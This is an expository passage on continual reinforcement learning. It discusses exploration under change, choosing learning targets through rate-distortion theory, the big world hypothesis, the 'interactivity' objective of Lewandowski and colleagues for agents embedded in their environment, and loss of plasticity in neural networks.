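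A faster rate of change thus reduced exploration in the drifting bandit but increased it in the Markov decision process. These results are compatible because faster change has two opposing effects in both settings, and either can be stronger. Old information goes out of date sooner, which gives the agent more to learn, but new information does too, which makes learning it less valuable. In the coin example, the agent explores at a steady rate when $q$ is 0.001, but not at all when $q$ is 0 and it already knows coin 2, or when $q$ is 0.999.

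None of these environments contains a trap, and the advice to never stop exploring is safe to follow only where the agent can recover from its mistakes.

### Choosing what to learn

An agent with limited memory also has to decide what is worth learning. Kumar and colleagues call what an agent tries to learn its *learning target*. A useful target must support good decisions, be easy to act on and be learnable in a reasonable time. In a bandit problem, the target could be the success rate of every arm, the identity of the best arm, or just an arm that is good enough.

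The room with unlimited levers shows how different these targets can be. Each lever has a success rate drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The agent can't learn every lever's success rate, and it can't find the best lever, since there is always a better one further along. Suppose it instead looks for the first lever in the row with a success rate of at least 0.9. One lever in ten qualifies, so with a good code, recording which lever it is takes about 4.7 bits on average.

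*Rate-distortion theory*, a branch of information theory, describes this trade-off between accuracy and memory. It calculates how many bits an approximation needs if its error must stay below some tolerance $\epsilon$. Dilip Arumugam and Benjamin Van Roy applied it in 2021 to the question of what an agent should learn. In one example from Kumar and colleagues, an unknown real number $\theta$ determines the bias of a coin. Storing $\theta$ exactly would take infinitely many bits, but an approximation that costs at most $\epsilon$ nats per prediction needs no more than

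$$\tfrac12\ln\Big(1+\frac1\epsilon\Big)$$

nats. That is about 3.3 bits for $\epsilon=0.01$ and 6.6 bits for $\epsilon=0.0001$. Making the tolerance a hundred times stricter only doubles the memory.

The same calculation limits regret. If an agent predicts as well as its data allow, its average regret per step after $T$ steps is at most $\epsilon$ plus the number of nats the approximation needs divided by $T$. For this coin, the limit is about 0.03 nats after 100 steps and 0.0005 after 10,000. In a complicated environment, even a rough approximation might need far more memory than the agent has. The agent can still do well if it learns only what it will need soon and replaces that information later.

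This theory measures how much information a target contains, but not how much computation the agent needs to find it. Even a target as short as the solution to a 3-SAT problem can take an enormous amount of computation to find.

Learning about the wrong things can also waste computation. In another case study, an agent had to predict one of 100 yes-or-no signals. Nine of the others depended on the same hidden quantity, and the remaining 90 were irrelevant. An agent that learned which signals were related eventually predicted as well as one that knew from the start. It also predicted better than a simpler agent that looked only at the target signal, but it used roughly 100 times as much computation per step. The proposed objective would require comparing agents on the same budget, and the study doesn't show how well the simpler agent could have predicted with that much computation.

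### How big is the world?

The case for endless learning is strongest if agents will always be too small for their environment. Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton named this idea the *big world hypothesis* in 2024. An agent in a big world can't represent the best fixed policy, so it should keep adjusting an approximate one to its current circumstances.

*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that agents might not catch up even as computers get more powerful, because more computing power also lets them sense the world in more detail. For example, if a robot's camera goes from 100 by 100 pixels to 1,000 by 1,000, the robot has a hundred times as many pixels to process in each image.

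*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* contrasts this view with the *platonic representation hypothesis* of Huh and colleagues, also from 2024, which holds that models trained on ever richer data are likely to approach the underlying function that generates reality. An agent trained in a sufficiently good simulation could then move to the real world without further learning.

Both hypotheses concern what future agents can achieve, and no experiment has settled either. An agent doesn't need to model the whole world to do a particular job well. The big world hypothesis is more plausible for an agent that must deal with people, markets and other learning agents, since these may change in response to its actions.

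### An agent inside its environment

In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) agree that agents face a world bigger than themselves but object to imposing a limit on the agent from outside. The designer has to choose the limit, and the choice can be arbitrary. An information limit is also hard to measure and enforce except in very simple cases. They are also reluctant to define a problem in a way that rules out making the agent larger, because larger models have brought much of the progress in machine learning.

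Their alternative is to place the agent inside its environment. One example is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells. Each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. The grid can simulate any computer program, so a patch of cells could contain a program that acts as an agent. The agent would observe and act through the cells around the patch. AIXI, by contrast, is outside its environment and has unlimited computing power.

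An agent of this kind is always smaller than its world, however large it becomes. Its patch has finitely many states, so it cannot produce some patterns of behaviour. The environment may also need several steps to carry out one step of the agent's program, so thinking takes time even without a separate penalty for computation.

Lewandowski and colleagues also replace reward with a goal called *interactivity*. Let $K(x)$ be the length of the shortest program that produces the sequence $x$, and $K(x\mid y)$ the length if the program can also use $y$. An agent's interactivity is

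$$K(\text{future})-K(\text{future}\mid\text{past}),$$

where "past" and "future" are sequences of its observations and actions. An agent that always does the same thing scores close to zero, because a short program describes its future. An agent that acts randomly also scores close to zero, because its past doesn't help to predict what it will do. To score highly, its behaviour must be complex but predictable from its experience.

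Lewandowski and colleagues prove that an agent's maximum interactivity grows with its capacity, and that an agent lowers its maximum if it stops learning. In the general version of the theorem, an agent stops learning when its internal state no longer changes. This is a weak notion of learning, because any change of state counts. A music box that repeats a long random tune would count as learning because its state changes with every note, but it never adapts to anything. Its interactivity would still be close to the maximum for its size, because its behaviour is complex and its past predicts its future perfectly. Lewandowski and colleagues describe the link between interactivity and adaptability as speculative.

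The length of the shortest program generally cannot be computed, so the experiments use prediction errors instead. The agent sees only its own actions, each a list of 1,000 numbers. A predictor forecasts future actions, and a policy chooses them. The score is the predictor's error if it stops learning minus its error if it continues. To score well, the policy must keep producing behaviour that is new to the predictor but still learnable.

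They compared two kinds of policy network. One used standard ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. The other was purely linear, so each layer only formed weighted sums. The linear network maintained its score by producing a slowly changing wave. The ReLU network's score collapsed, and its actions had no predictable structure. Making the linear network wider raised its score slightly, and making it deeper raised it a lot.

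The experiment tested only one training method on an artificial task. The networks had at most four layers, but training looked ten steps ahead, which made the calculation behave like a network with 40 layers. Lewandowski and colleagues note that the resulting instability could partly explain why the ReLU network failed. Restricting the predictor to linear functions also brings back a limit chosen by the designers.

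Interactivity avoids an arbitrary limit on the agent, but it rewards complex, learnable behaviour whether or not that behaviour achieves anything. If the agent has a job to do, a designer can't use interactivity to judge whether a piece of knowledge is worth the memory and computation it takes, but can use average reward to do so.

### Networks that lose the ability to learn

Neural networks often become worse at learning new things after long training, a problem called *loss of plasticity*. This happened to the network with ten units per layer in the digit experiments. Kumar and colleagues attribute its decline to a lack of capacity to both remember old tasks and learn new ones.

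Lack of capacity can't fully explain loss of plasticity. A linear network can represent only linear functions, however many layers it has, so it is less expressive than a ReLU network of the same size. Yet in experiments by Lewandowski and colleagues, the linear network kept adapting while the ReLU network didn't. They cite earlier studies in which linear methods also avoided loss of plasticity. Training can evidently reduce a network's ability to learn even when the network still has enough capacity for what it needs to learn. The information-theoretic analysis of forgetting and implasticity doesn't account for this, because it assumes that the agent makes perfect use of what it stores.

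Many companies avoid the problem by regularly training a new model from scratch. A firm that forecasts electricity prices might train a new network every month on the last twelve months of data. The new network learns as well as the first one did, but it gains nothing from the computation used to train earlier ones, and it can't learn any skill that requires more than a year of data.
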